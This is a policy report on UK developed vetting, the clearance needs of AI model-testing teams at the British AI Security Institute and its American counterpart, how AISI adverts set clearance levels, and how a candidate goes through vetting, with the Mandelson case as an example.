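# Developed vetting delays in the UK and the recognition of clearances between the British and American AI institutes

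## The two institutes and the clearances behind their work

Developed vetting (DV) is the British security clearance for people who work with TOP SECRET material often and without supervision. It matters for AI policy because some tests of advanced AI models, especially those about chemical and biological weapons, draw on classified information. The people who write these tests and judge the results need clearance before they can start.

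The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that examine the most capable AI models, often before release. They have tested models together. Each relies on its own country's clearance system for secret work, so a joint test that involves secret material needs people whom both governments trust to see it.

### AISI

According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and took its present form at that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park, because ministers wanted technical expertise about AI inside government. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when "Safety" was changed to "Security" to mark a focus on dangers such as weapons development and cyber-attacks.

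AISI's staff get access to several leading models before the public does, and look for dangerous abilities and ways round the developers' safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI also has close ties to the secret side of government. According to Transformer, its interim director is a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency.

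AISI's place in government changed in 2026, and some official pages are out of date. It used to belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which its careers page still names as its parent. The government broke up that department after the change of prime minister that summer. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. By 23 September the Cabinet Office had published the notice *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which is consistent with the move having taken effect.

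The July reorganisation also affects United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), which carries out most British clearance checks. UKSV already belonged to the Cabinet Office, and the government now plans to run security vetting through a new OneGov Delivery Agency at arm's length from ministers. AISI and the vetting service it relies on will therefore both be linked to the Cabinet Office. This gives little reason to expect faster clearances for AISI, since the fact sheet contains no promise of priority and moving a vetting service into a new agency could slow it for a while as easily as speed it up.

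### CAISI

The American institute has had three names. It was founded in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because of a late-September executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order. This report uses CAISI, the name on the institute's 2026 testing agreements.

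The American centre's public remit does not include secret work. Its mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, and names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This work produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 models on it. They got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The aim is to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows. In November 2026 the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating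 SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February.

Scale keeps the DualChem questions confidential so that models cannot learn them in advance, but the questions are not classified. Much chemical testing can evidently use confidential but unclassified material, which matters when a team has to decide what its uncleared members can do.

Some of CAISI's work extends to classified settings. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some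 on unreleased models. Since CAISI's remit is unclassified, it most likely leads the unclassified part of a test, while agencies that own classified information, such as the Departments of Defense and Energy, bring it in under their own rules. This is an inference from the two documents, neither of which sets out the division of labour.

CAISI's position within government is also less settled than its place in NIST suggests. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently begun to oversee the centre informally, and that the centre's officials had been asked to report to a White House office. The centre also has no permanent head. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned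 after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

According to the same report, the centre no longer publishes its research, and Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre's model assessments in June. Some work is still public. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month, and the uplift guidance came out in November. But outsiders have less information about how CAISI tests American models than they did a year ago.

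### How the two compare

The British institute, AISI, is much larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ, perhaps because they use different budget years. Either way, CAISI has few people to spare for a joint project, and probably fewer with the right clearance.

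Neither institute can compel a developer to do anything. They see models early because companies agree to show them, so the companies largely set the timetable. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing. NIST lists a joint test of a model before its release, carried out when both institutes still had "Safety" in their names.

### What the classifications mean

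Britain classifies government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, depending on the harm a leak could do, as SecurityClearedJobs' *National security vetting UK* explains. The United States also has three tiers, which Executive Order 13526 of 2009 defines by the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security. The top two tiers have the same names in both countries, but the lowest tiers do not correspond.

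| Britain | United States | American threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OFFICIAL | Unclassified, including "controlled unclassified information" | None |
| No tier since 2014 | CONFIDENTIAL | Damage |
| SECRET | SECRET | Serious damage |
| TOP SECRET | TOP SECRET | Exceptionally grave damage |

Americans can easily misread the British classification OFFICIAL. It covers the great majority of ordinary government business, from routine letters to fairly sensitive policy papers, so a British document can be classified and still be roughly what an American would call unclassified. An "unclassified" CAISI evaluation would usually be OFFICIAL if AISI ran it.

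Both countries can also restrict access to a subject within a tier. In Britain, a codeword on a document limits it to people the government has specifically admitted to that subject. The American equivalent is a compartment. A scientist cleared for TOP SECRET may therefore still have no access to documents marked with a particular codeword.

### The British ladder of checks

Clearances are given to people, unlike classifications, which apply to documents. UKSV's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, lists five main levels of clearance: the Accreditation Check, the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), Level 1B, the Security Check (SC) and DV. AISI's careers page mentions only CTC, SC and DV. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) sits below all five levels and is strictly a pre-employment check, not a clearance. It covers identity, the right to work, recent employment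 and unspent criminal convictions, and anyone seeking a clearance must also pass it.

*National security vetting clearance levels* gives the official definition of SC, and an older government overview, also titled *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, gives the definition of CTC. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains who needs DV. The available sources for two of the review periods are weaker. The CTC period comes from *Top Security Clearance Levels in the UK*, a guide by the screening company Advanced Vetting, and the DV period comes from the job site Careers in Defence. A sponsor (the employer or department that asks for a person's vetting) should confirm both periods with UKSV before planning around them.

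| Check | What it opens | When it comes up for review |
|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Ordinary work at OFFICIAL; the first step to every clearance | Part of hiring |
| CTC | Work close to public figures; unescorted entry to sites at risk of terrorist attack | Valid for up to 10 years |
| SC | Frequent, unsupervised access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | After 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
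| DV | Frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET; any access to TOP SECRET codeword material | At least every 7 years |

The review periods are upper limits. For SC, the official who carries the risk can call a review at any time, or issue shorter clearances to a whole category of people whom the department oversees less closely day to day, such as subcontractors. This could apply to specialists an institute borrows from universities or firms.

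CTC covers proximity to people and places, so it does little for a tester who needs to read secret documents. The step from SC to DV matters more. An SC holder may occasionally see TOP SECRET material under supervision, so a team member waiting for DV can still do some work with it. But even a single look at TOP SECRET codeword material requires DV. Some intelligence on foreign weapons programmes very likely carries codewords, though no public document shows how much of it enters AI testing.

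The Enhanced Security Check (eSC) is a level between SC and DV. It adds a financial questionnaire, an internet questionnaire and a long interview to the SC checks. According to Careers in Defence, its uses include access to SECRET codeword material. It does not replace DV for TOP SECRET work.

According to the Institute for Government, DV can also apply to people who have no direct access to secret material but could do as much damage as someone who does. The administrator of a computer system that stores TOP SECRET test results is an obvious candidate. A testing team may therefore need clearances for staff other than its scientists.

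### Clearance, need to know and nationality

A clearance is roughly a finding that a person is trustworthy enough to be considered for access. It does not by itself let them see everything at its level, though people often talk as if it did. Two more conditions apply each time they want to see something.

Suppose a British biologist at AISI who holds DV is asked to judge whether a model's answers about a dangerous virus go beyond what is already public. She has a need to know what is in a TOP SECRET assessment of that virus because her task requires it. Her DV does not give her a need to know about a nerve agent that a colleague is working on. If she moves to another project, her need to know about the virus ends that day, but she keeps her clearance.

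If the assessment is American, access also depends on its release marking, the label that lists which nationalities may see it. Foreign nationals cannot read a document marked NOFORN, however high their clearance. American and British nationals can read one marked REL TO USA, GBR if they also have the clearance and the need to know. British departments use similar labels, such as UK EYES ONLY, to keep documents from citizens of other countries.

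This last condition could be a serious problem for AISI, which can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts. A Brazilian or Indian virologist there might be more skilled than a British or American colleague, and might even hold SC, but still could not read a document labelled for the United States and Britain only. Faster vetting would not help. The country that owns the document would have to agree to widen the label, or someone else would have to read it.

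The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) share intelligence under arrangements that grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement. Separate rules determine whether an American agency will rely on a British DV, since sharing intelligence does not by itself mean accepting each other's clearances.

### What this means for a small team

The Institute for Government observes that vetting times vary significantly. This variation does more harm to a small team than to a large one. A big department with hundreds of DV holders can absorb one late clearance, but a five-person team that tests models for chemical and biological risk might have only two DV holders. The other three can write questions from the open literature and build the test software, but anything that depends on TOP SECRET material goes through those two. If one of them takes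 another job, the team loses half of that capacity, and a replacement may have to start the vetting process from the beginning.

Developers' release schedules make this worse. A company that offers a model for testing before release usually keeps the offer open for days or weeks, and it has no obligation to wait for a tester's DV clearance. An institute therefore needs cleared testers in place before it knows which model is coming or when.

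Working with an ally further reduces the number of people who can take part. AISI might have someone with DV and the right expertise, but a joint test could still stall because the American side has not yet confirmed the clearance, or because a crucial document has a marking that bars that person from seeing it. CAISI would have the same problems with the British side, and a smaller staff to choose from. Both institutes need to work out how much of a joint test they can do with the few people both governments accept, and how much they can move to a lower classification level so that the rest of the team can help.

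## Deciding which testing posts need developed vetting

The employer decides whether a job needs DV, and UKSV only carries out the checks. *National security vetting*, the government's current page on clearance levels, assigns the decision to the departmental authority responsible for the post. For AISI, that was the science department until the summer of 2026 and is now presumably the Cabinet Office. AISI's job adverts are the best public evidence of how it sets these levels, but they contradict each other on several points that matter to candidates.

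### What AISI asks for

In July 2026 AISI advertised two posts with the same closing date. One was a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, who would protect AISI's computing platform. The other was a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*, who would plan the research of the team that tests models for chemical and biological risks. The manager's duties included dealing with the Ministry of Defence and its science laboratory, Dstl, and working out what the team needed to use classified computers.

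Two scientific posts on the Chem-Bio team followed, with a deadline of 6 September. The *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* would design tests and the rubrics for marking them. The *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* would study specialised systems, such as those that design proteins. By mid-October AISI was also advertising for a *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* to build the software platform that the team's projects share. The latest advert, as it stood in late November, is *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, an open call for engineers and scientists of any seniority who want to join the team but see no suitable vacancy.

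AISI's careers page covers all its teams and gives more general rules. The last row of the table shows those rules as of November.

| Post | Date in 2026 | Clearance | UK residence | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform security engineer | July | SC | Normally the past 5 years | Any may apply |
| Chem-Bio programme manager | July | SC; perhaps DV | 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV | Any may apply |
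| Virologist; biological models scientist | September | SC, and DV as well | 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV | Any may apply, but the form asks about five citizenships |
| Chem-Bio software engineer | October | SC; perhaps DV | 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV | UK nationals only |
| Any Chem-Bio post (open call) | November | DV | 5 of the last 10 years, with 12 months in a row | Any may apply |
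| AISI in general (careers page) | November | Varies; none for some posts | 2 or more years for CTC and SC, 10 or more for DV | Almost any, for technical posts |

Every recruit must pass the BPSS, even for a post without vetting. AISI's standard text also includes a "strong preference" for people eligible for CTC.

The residence rules are the most confusing part because the sources differ. A biochemist who moved to London six years ago and stayed would meet the residence requirement for DV under the open call and for SC under every advert, but would be four years short of the DV requirement on the careers page. A colleague who arrived three years ago would have enough residence for SC under the careers page but not under the adverts. Someone who reads only one of these pages could easily rule themselves out of a job they could get, or spend weeks on an application that could not succeed.

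The nationality rules are nearly as muddled. The software engineer's job is a reserved post, meaning a civil service job open only to UK nationals (including dual nationals). Yet the same advert includes AISI's standard invitation to people of any nationality. The reserved-post rule presumably applies. Oddly, AISI reserves the engineer's job, which may need DV, but does not describe the virologist's job as reserved, although it definitely needs DV. On the application forms for the two scientific posts, AISI asks whether the candidate is a citizen of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. AISI gives no reason, but these are the Five Eyes countries, so the question may well be about release markings.

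The adverts also differ on when a recruit can start. From July to October, AISI made appointment conditional on SC, with DV as a further requirement for some posts, so a recruit could presumably start with SC alone. In the November call, appointment depends on DV. Read literally, this means nobody on the Chem-Bio team could start until DV, which takes longer, was complete. The requirement may be flexible, since the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) allows departments to make conditional appointments while vetting continues, after a risk assessment. A newer edition came out in January 2022, so a sponsor should check the current wording.

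Until October, the clearance required depended roughly on the type of job: scientists needed DV, the people supporting them might need DV, and platform security staff needed SC. The November call no longer makes that distinction within the Chem-Bio team. AISI may have tightened its policy in the autumn, or it may have written one simple paragraph to cover posts that do not exist yet. A deliberate change seems more likely because the new residence rule is so precise.

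### Where the residence rule comes from

Each of these adverts refers readers to the GOV.UK page on clearance levels for more detail on eligibility. That page, last updated in September 2024, gives no residence period for SC or DV. It mentions residence only under the BPSS, where it says that UK residence may affect which checks are done. The government's guidance pack for DV applicants gives no residence period either.

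The standard residence requirements are not public. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025), a guide for inspectors of the civil nuclear industry, they are part of the Cabinet Office's Personnel Security Policy, which is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The public controls document of 2018 gives only a range, from three to ten years depending on the clearance. Any minimum exists because investigators need enough of a British record to check. A shortfall is therefore "not necessarily a bar", and the person deciding has to consider what evidence is available. In the nuclear industry, employers must ask the regulator before they sponsor someone who falls short.

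Employers apply the rule differently. Kent Police count only the years immediately before an application and do not let candidates add up separate periods in the UK, whereas AISI's "5 out of the last 10" allows this. HMGCC, a government body that develops technology for national security, asks for seven of the last ten years in its *Application process*, but makes allowances for people who studied abroad or lived overseas with their parents.

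Ten years of UK residence is probably the usual expectation for DV, and AISI has probably decided to sponsor some people with less. A candidate who has lived in Britain for between five and ten years should ask AISI which rule applies to the post, and get the answer in writing. AISI could make this unnecessary by correcting its careers page.

### Cyber posts

The security engineer's advert is a poor guide to the clearance that cyber testing needs, because that team defends AISI's own systems rather than measuring how well models can hack. Its engineers work on identity controls, passwords and encryption keys, which would need DV on a TOP SECRET system, so if SC is enough for them, AISI's main platform probably holds no TOP SECRET material. The programme manager's work on access to classified computers also suggests this, so secret tests most likely run on separate machines.

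The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers a closer comparison for cyber testing. In June 2026 it advertised for researchers to join its Offensive Security Unit and run controlled experiments on how AI could help attackers break into systems. Applicants had to be eligible for DV. They also had to give their current nationality, nationality at birth and place of birth in the cover letter, and account for where they had lived over the past ten years. The Turing would not proceed with applications that left these out. The government's defence and security partners also run their own check on the successful candidate, and the Turing warns that birthplace, former nationalities and foreign connections can each limit who may do the job.

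The Turing may have a looser residence rule than AISI. It says its national security posts usually require 5 to 10 years of continuous residence in the UK "or a NATO country". An American who has never lived in Britain might meet that requirement but would fail every version of AISI's rule. The Turing offered £45,505 to £51,465 on a two-year contract, much less than AISI's technical salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. A slow clearance would use up a good part of a two-year contract, so the Turing's insistence on DV is a stronger sign that it considers the access necessary.

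### Working out the level for a post

A manager can best decide by listing the documents and systems the person will use in the first year. Job titles are little help, since two people called "research scientist" may need quite different access. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, government policy sets mandatory minimum clearances for access to government information, so a manager can change which material a post involves but cannot accept a lower clearance for the same material.

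With the list in hand, she can work through five questions, which follow the government's published criteria except for the last:

1. What is the most sensitive material on the list? Any TOP SECRET codeword material means DV, and SECRET codeword material means the Enhanced Security Check. If nothing goes above OFFICIAL, the BPSS covers the access.
2. Does any of it come from another country? Some foreign material requires SC or DV in its own right, and agreements with allies can affect the level, so the manager should ask whoever holds the material before she advertises the post.
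3. How often will the person see TOP SECRET material, and will anyone supervise? Frequent, unsupervised access means DV.
4. Could the person do the same damage without official access? If so, as with the administrator of a TOP SECRET system, the post needs DV. Access to certain other government systems calls for the Enhanced Security Check.
5. Could somebody else do the sensitive part? If so, the manager can redesign the post and go through the questions again.

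The third question is the most open to argument because the GOV.UK page doesn't say how often counts as "frequent". Two supervised afternoons a year clearly need only SC, and weekly unsupervised reading clearly needs DV, but a team preparing for a big test might need a fortnight of intensive access and then none for months. The sensible course is to write down the expected pattern of access and have the department's security adviser agree to it before the post is advertised.

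A post's vetting requirement can change later. Under the Cabinet Office's controls, the department reassesses people whose new duties give them greater access to sensitive information. A recruit can therefore start with SC and go through DV when the work requires it, as in AISI's adverts for the software engineer and the programme manager.

### Splitting the task

Asking the fifth question can save a team from needing several clearances. To test a model for chemical or biological risk, the team has to choose which threats to cover, write questions, build the software, run the model and mark the answers. Secret information is most useful at the start, where it can show which agents and production steps worry the government, and at the end, where it can help an expert judge whether an answer would be of any use to a real attacker. Much of the rest is ordinary science and engineering that needs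 no classified material, as with DualChem.

Splitting the work between cleared and uncleared staff can still reveal secret information. If a cleared scientist reads a secret assessment and then asks an uncleared colleague for forty questions about one obscure step in growing a virus, the colleague will have a good idea of what the assessment covers. It would be safer to ask for questions across the whole field and let the cleared scientist choose from them in private. That costs more because the team discards most of the questions it commissioned.

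Test logs are easier to overlook. Software that puts a question to a model usually records both the question and the answer, so anyone who opens the logs to fix a fault can read the test. A person who sees enough harmless fragments may also be able to piece together the secret, and the criteria for SC already include people who could get "a comprehensive picture" of a SECRET project.

Before declaring that a question drawn from a secret document is unclassified, the team would normally need agreement from the document's owner. That could take a while if the owner is an American agency.

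### Two invented cases

An engineer who builds the scoring software but never sees the real questions does not need DV, judged only by what he has access to, because he handles nothing secret. His program sends each question to the model, collects the answer and compares it with a marking guide. He develops it using dummy questions about household chemistry.

The fourth question is harder for him. His code will run on the machine that holds the real questions, and a dishonest engineer could make it copy them somewhere else. Giving him administrator rights on that machine would be riskier. The team can deal with both problems if a DV-cleared colleague reviews the code, installs it on a machine with no outside connection and sends back error reports with the questions removed. SC should then be enough. With SC, he could also look, under supervision, at any bug that appears only with real questions,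 unless the questions carry a codeword.

This depends on having a DV-cleared colleague who can read code. A team of five may not have one, and then the engineer will need DV. AISI's October advert for a similar post, which required SC, and DV only if needed, looks about right on this analysis.

If a virologist writes the questions and marking guide only from published papers, her access does not justify DV either. But someone has to decide which viruses and laboratory steps belong in the test, and tell officials whether a model's answers would help an attacker. To do that well, she will probably want intelligence on what hostile states and groups have tried. Some of it is likely to be TOP SECRET, and she needs DV to see even one codeword document.

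With a second virologist, the team could split the work. One could hold DV, choose the threats and judge the answers, while the other, with SC or less, wrote questions from the open literature. The second might never learn which of her questions the team used, which is frustrating for a scientist who wants to improve them.

AISI's adverts only partly fit this reasoning. The virologist's post requires DV, as expected. The post for biological models requires it too, although its listed duties rely on published results, biological datasets, expert review and work with outside laboratories. The programme manager, whose listed duties mention classified computers, only "may" need it. Perhaps the biological models post involves secret work that AISI does not advertise. Otherwise, AISI seems to set DV requirements partly by profession, and since November by team, without assessing what each post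 has access to.

### Is it worth asking everyone for DV?

There is a good case for requiring DV for every post on a small team. If everyone holds it, the manager can put any of them on secret work as soon as a developer offers a model, and colleagues can discuss a result without checking who is in the room. It also avoids the difficulties of splitting the team. In its September adverts, AISI said it expected the Chem-Bio team to work more closely with the security services over the following year than ever before. If that means regular briefings with codeword material for the whole team, everyone who attends needs DV.

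Under the published rules, flexibility is a weaker argument for DV than for SC. The *National security vetting* page allows SC for people who could not make reasonable career progress without it, but DV has no equivalent ground. An employer that may want to move someone onto secret work next year therefore has a recognised reason to seek SC, but a doubtful one to seek DV. The Cabinet Office also expects vetting to be proportionate to the risk, so an employer that wants DV for a whole team should be able to say what access each post involves.

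The main drawback of requiring DV for every post is that it makes recruitment harder. Few people understand both dangerous viruses and advanced AI, and many of those who do have spent their careers moving between countries. The requirement rules out almost anyone who has lived in Britain for less than five of the last ten years, so AISI's offer to hire "almost all nationalities" means much less for the Chem-Bio team than for the rest of the institute.

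Foreign specialists who pass vetting may still face limits. In the civil nuclear industry, the Office for Nuclear Regulation requires employers to bar people without British citizenship from documents marked UK Eyes Only. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, states that relatively few posts are still reserved for UK nationals. It also states that vetting officers may need to understand time spent in countries with which Britain has difficult relations. A specialist with a long career in such a country may find the process harder than the nationality rules suggest.

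Making appointment depend on DV also delays the recruit's start. The government advises DV applicants who have a job not to hand in their notice until they hear the decision. AISI gets no work from the recruit during the wait, and other employers have more time to make a better offer. Under an SC-first rule, the recruit can start on open material while DV continues.

On balance, the approach in the July to October adverts looks better than the November one. DV should go to the scientists who choose threats and judge answers, to anyone who administers the classified machines, and to one or two others as cover in case somebody leaves. SC should be enough for the rest. That would change if most of the team needs TOP SECRET material every week, which only AISI knows.

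## Taking a candidate through developed vetting

Once a manager decides that a post needs DV, the case passes between the candidate, the sponsor, UKSV and the final decision-maker, any of whom can delay it. The candidate has more influence over the timetable than most people expect, because many of the delays that people outside government can prevent come from missing paperwork and unanswered messages.

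Suppose AISI wants to hire a British virologist who spent four of the past ten years at a laboratory in Singapore. She is married to a German who runs a small business, and she owns shares in a private AI company where she once worked. She meets the residence rule in AISI's November advert, and nothing about her is suspicious, but vetting officers would have a lot to check.

### Opening the case

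The process starts with the sponsor, usually a human resources officer or, in a company, the security controller. According to UKSV's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the sponsor must confirm that the role requires clearance and that the BPSS checks are complete. The sponsor then creates the application, and the candidate receives a link to a questionnaire. For a contractor, the organisation that needs the clearance acts as sponsor, so AISI's department would presumably sponsor a biologist on loan from a university.

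The employer carries out the BPSS, so a slow baseline check delays the candidate before UKSV has a case to work on. This is also the first stage at which foreign residence can cause difficulty. For the virologist, the employer will probably have to confirm her years in Singapore with a laboratory that has no particular reason to reply quickly. She can help by supplying exact dates and the name of a contact there who responds to email.

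### The questionnaire

The candidate fills in the DV security questionnaire through UKSV's online portal. She also completes a questionnaire about her finances and, according to UKSV's guidance pack, *DV*, another about her internet use. UKSV may also check people she names on the security questionnaire. Her husband should know this before she enters his details, and she will need accurate information from him.

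If an answer is unclear or incomplete, UKSV contacts the candidate by telephone, email or post, and it may cancel the application if she does not reply. UKSV recommends giving a work email address as the main contact because work accounts are usually more secure, but the virologist could lose access to hers if she leaves her university during the process. She should add a personal address and check both.

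### Records and money

UKSV then checks the candidate against records held elsewhere. *National security vetting* lists the main ones for DV: criminal records, including the spent convictions that the BPSS leaves out; credit reference agency records; Security Service (MI5) files; and departmental or company records, including staff reports and sick leave. UKSV warns that checks by other agencies sometimes cause delays outside its control. The candidate cannot shorten these delays, and the sponsor can do little more than ask about them.

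As well as running a credit check, UKSV reviews what the candidate owns, owes, earns and spends, individually and jointly with a spouse or partner. It may ask for the last three months of bank and card statements, loan and mortgage papers, payslips, records of savings and investments, and business accounts. It also asks for any other document that helps explain a figure on the financial questionnaire.

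UKSV says that late documents are likely to delay a clearance. Complex finances or a life abroad very probably delay it too, because they increase the number of documents and people involved, though UKSV's guidance for applicants does not say so. The virologist may have to produce her husband's business accounts, statements from a Singapore bank and papers showing how she acquired her shares. Assembling everything might take her several weeks, whereas someone with one salary and a British current account could do it in an evening. She should therefore start when she accepts the job offer and not wait for UKSV to ask.

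### Referees and the interview

The candidate nominates supervisors and referees, and UKSV contacts those it considers most appropriate, who may give an interview or written testimony. A referee who has moved to another laboratory, or who mistakes a vetting officer's message for a scam, can easily hold up a case. The candidate should check that everyone's contact details are current and tell them all to expect contact.

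A Vetting Clearance Officer, a UKSV employee with specialist training, arranges the candidate's own interview. The first call may come from an unknown number. The interview usually lasts about three hours and is most often held by video during working hours. Topics include family and friends, health, drink and drugs, money, foreign travel, sexual history, political views and internet use. The officer wants to know whether the candidate is honest and reliable, and whether anyone could bribe or blackmail her. The candidate can ask for breaks, for an officer of the same sex, or for an explanation of any question. Vetting is voluntary, so she may also refuse the interview, but then she cannot get the clearance.

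It is less clear how far back the questions go. UKSV tells applicants that the interview covers all aspects of their lives. But in a September 2025 email quoted in LBC's *Fresh Mandelson files show Foreign Office defended vetting*, Ian Collard, a senior Foreign Office security official, wrote that vetting looks mainly at "close contacts of recent years" and is not meant to review a whole life in every area. Collard was defending a particular clearance and suggested that UKSV could explain this better, so a candidate should prepare for questions about any part of their life.

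UKSV may refuse a clearance, or withdraw it years later, if it finds that the candidate lied or held something back. It also tells applicants that the things people feel ashamed of usually have little or no security significance. Hiding an old affair or a period of debt can therefore harm a candidate more than disclosing it.

### Telling whether a case has stalled

UKSV's helpdesk does not give exact timescales, and it refers candidates who want an update to their sponsor. UKSV's guidance for applicants sets no date after which a case counts as stalled. DV can take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government, so a few weeks of silence are little evidence that a case has stalled.

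The sponsor can learn more by asking the candidate whether she has submitted the form, whether anyone has asked her for documents and whether her referees have heard from UKSV. The table shows the likely hold-up based on her answers. It is a practical reading of UKSV's guidance, not an official checklist.

| Last thing to happen | Likely hold-up | What the sponsor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate received the link | An inactive portal account, or missing dates and addresses | Ask which parts of the form are unfinished |
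| The candidate submitted the questionnaire | A missed message from UKSV, or a check at another agency | Have her search every inbox and spam folder, then ask UKSV whether it needs anything from her |
| UKSV asked for documents | Statements from a foreign bank, or a partner's accounts | Ask what is outstanding and tell UKSV when it will arrive |
| The interview took place, but the referees have heard nothing | Wrong contact details, or UKSV has not reached that stage | Have her confirm the details with each referee |
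| The interview and referee enquiries are finished | Another agency, or the person taking the decision | Ask whether UKSV has finished its work and who has the file |

A sponsor who asks about the application every fortnight and writes down the answers will notice when nothing has changed for two months. Without this record, the sponsor may not discover that UKSV has cancelled the application until the project is ready to start.

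### Who takes the decision

UKSV's guidance allows three possible decision-makers: UKSV itself, the department or police force that requires the clearance, or a security unit that serves several departments. The system is often summarised as "UKSV recommends and the department decides", which describes the best-known recent case but not every case. A sponsor should find out at the start who will make the decision.

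The department is accountable for the result, whoever makes the decision. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that UKSV provides a service to its customers, and that the department concerned remains accountable for appointments and for managing the risks that vetting finds (Parallel Parliament, *Public Appointments*, 2026). If AISI's parent department makes its DV decisions, the Cabinet Office will issue both the recommendation and the decision until UKSV moves to its new agency.

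If a candidate's conduct causes concern, the assessor considers how serious it was, how often it happened and why, whether it exposes the candidate to pressure, and what it implies about their reliability. Openness and having resolved the problem both count in the candidate's favour. The assessor weighs all this against the security requirements of the role, so the same history could disqualify someone from one post but not another.

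As well as granting or refusing DV outright, the decision-maker can grant it with "aftercare", which usually means an interim review 18 months to two years later that covers only the area of risk. DV may also come with caveats or restrictions to deal with a risk or a conflict of interest, and UKSV promises to discuss these fully with the candidate. The virologist's shares would create such a conflict, because she would be testing models made by the company she partly owns or by its competitors. A restriction might keep her away from those tests until she has sold her shares.

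According to UKSV, a refusal can also lead to a review of the clearance the person already has. A recruit who joins AISI with SC and then fails DV could therefore lose both the SC and the job they have been doing in the meantime. Candidates should hear about this before they agree to an SC-first start.

### What went wrong in the Mandelson case

The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British ambassador to Washington is the best-documented example of a department rejecting UKSV's advice. UKSV recommended against giving him DV, but the Foreign Office granted it anyway, according to Nation.Cymru's *Redactions to Mandelson documents ‘too broad’, says intelligence watchdog*. The MP David Reed dated the Foreign Office's decision to 29 January 2025 in a Commons question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Security Vetting Debate* (2026). The prime minister learned of the decision only at a meeting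 on 15 April 2026, according to Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson’s vetting decision raises concerns*.

The Foreign Office had the discretion to do this, but it is much harder to establish what it did to control the risk. The Foreign Affairs Committee, which investigated the appointment, found "no evidence" of what the mitigations were and no audit trail for the decisions behind the appointment. In August 2026 an MP asked whether the clearance had come with aftercare, caveats or restrictions. In its answer, *Lord Mandelson* (UK Parliament, 2026), the Foreign Office declined to say, citing its policy on individual personnel matters.

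Papers that the government released on 26 November show that one of the risks went unresolved for months. Mandelson had a stake in Global Counsel, a consultancy he had helped to found, and he came under pressure during vetting to distance himself from it. In March 2025 Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's top official, wrote that ideally the firm would have bought him out before he took up the post. Mandelson accepted an offer that month, but in July he was still complaining that the firm had not bought his shares, according to LBC.

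AISI could easily face a smaller version of this problem. Many of the specialists it wants have worked for private AI companies, whose shares can be hard to sell quickly. If the virologist's clearance depends on selling her shares, the condition needs a deadline, a named person to check that she has sold them, and a written rule about which work she avoids until she has. Her team leader must also know the rule, or nobody will apply it when a new model arrives.

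### The suspension and the Fulford review

On 17 April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV. It then extended the suspension to every department until Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, had completed a review of the vetting system. *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB* (2026), on the website Beyond the Vote, summarises the letter of 8 May in which Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary, gave these dates. At that point the government expected the review to take no more than two months.

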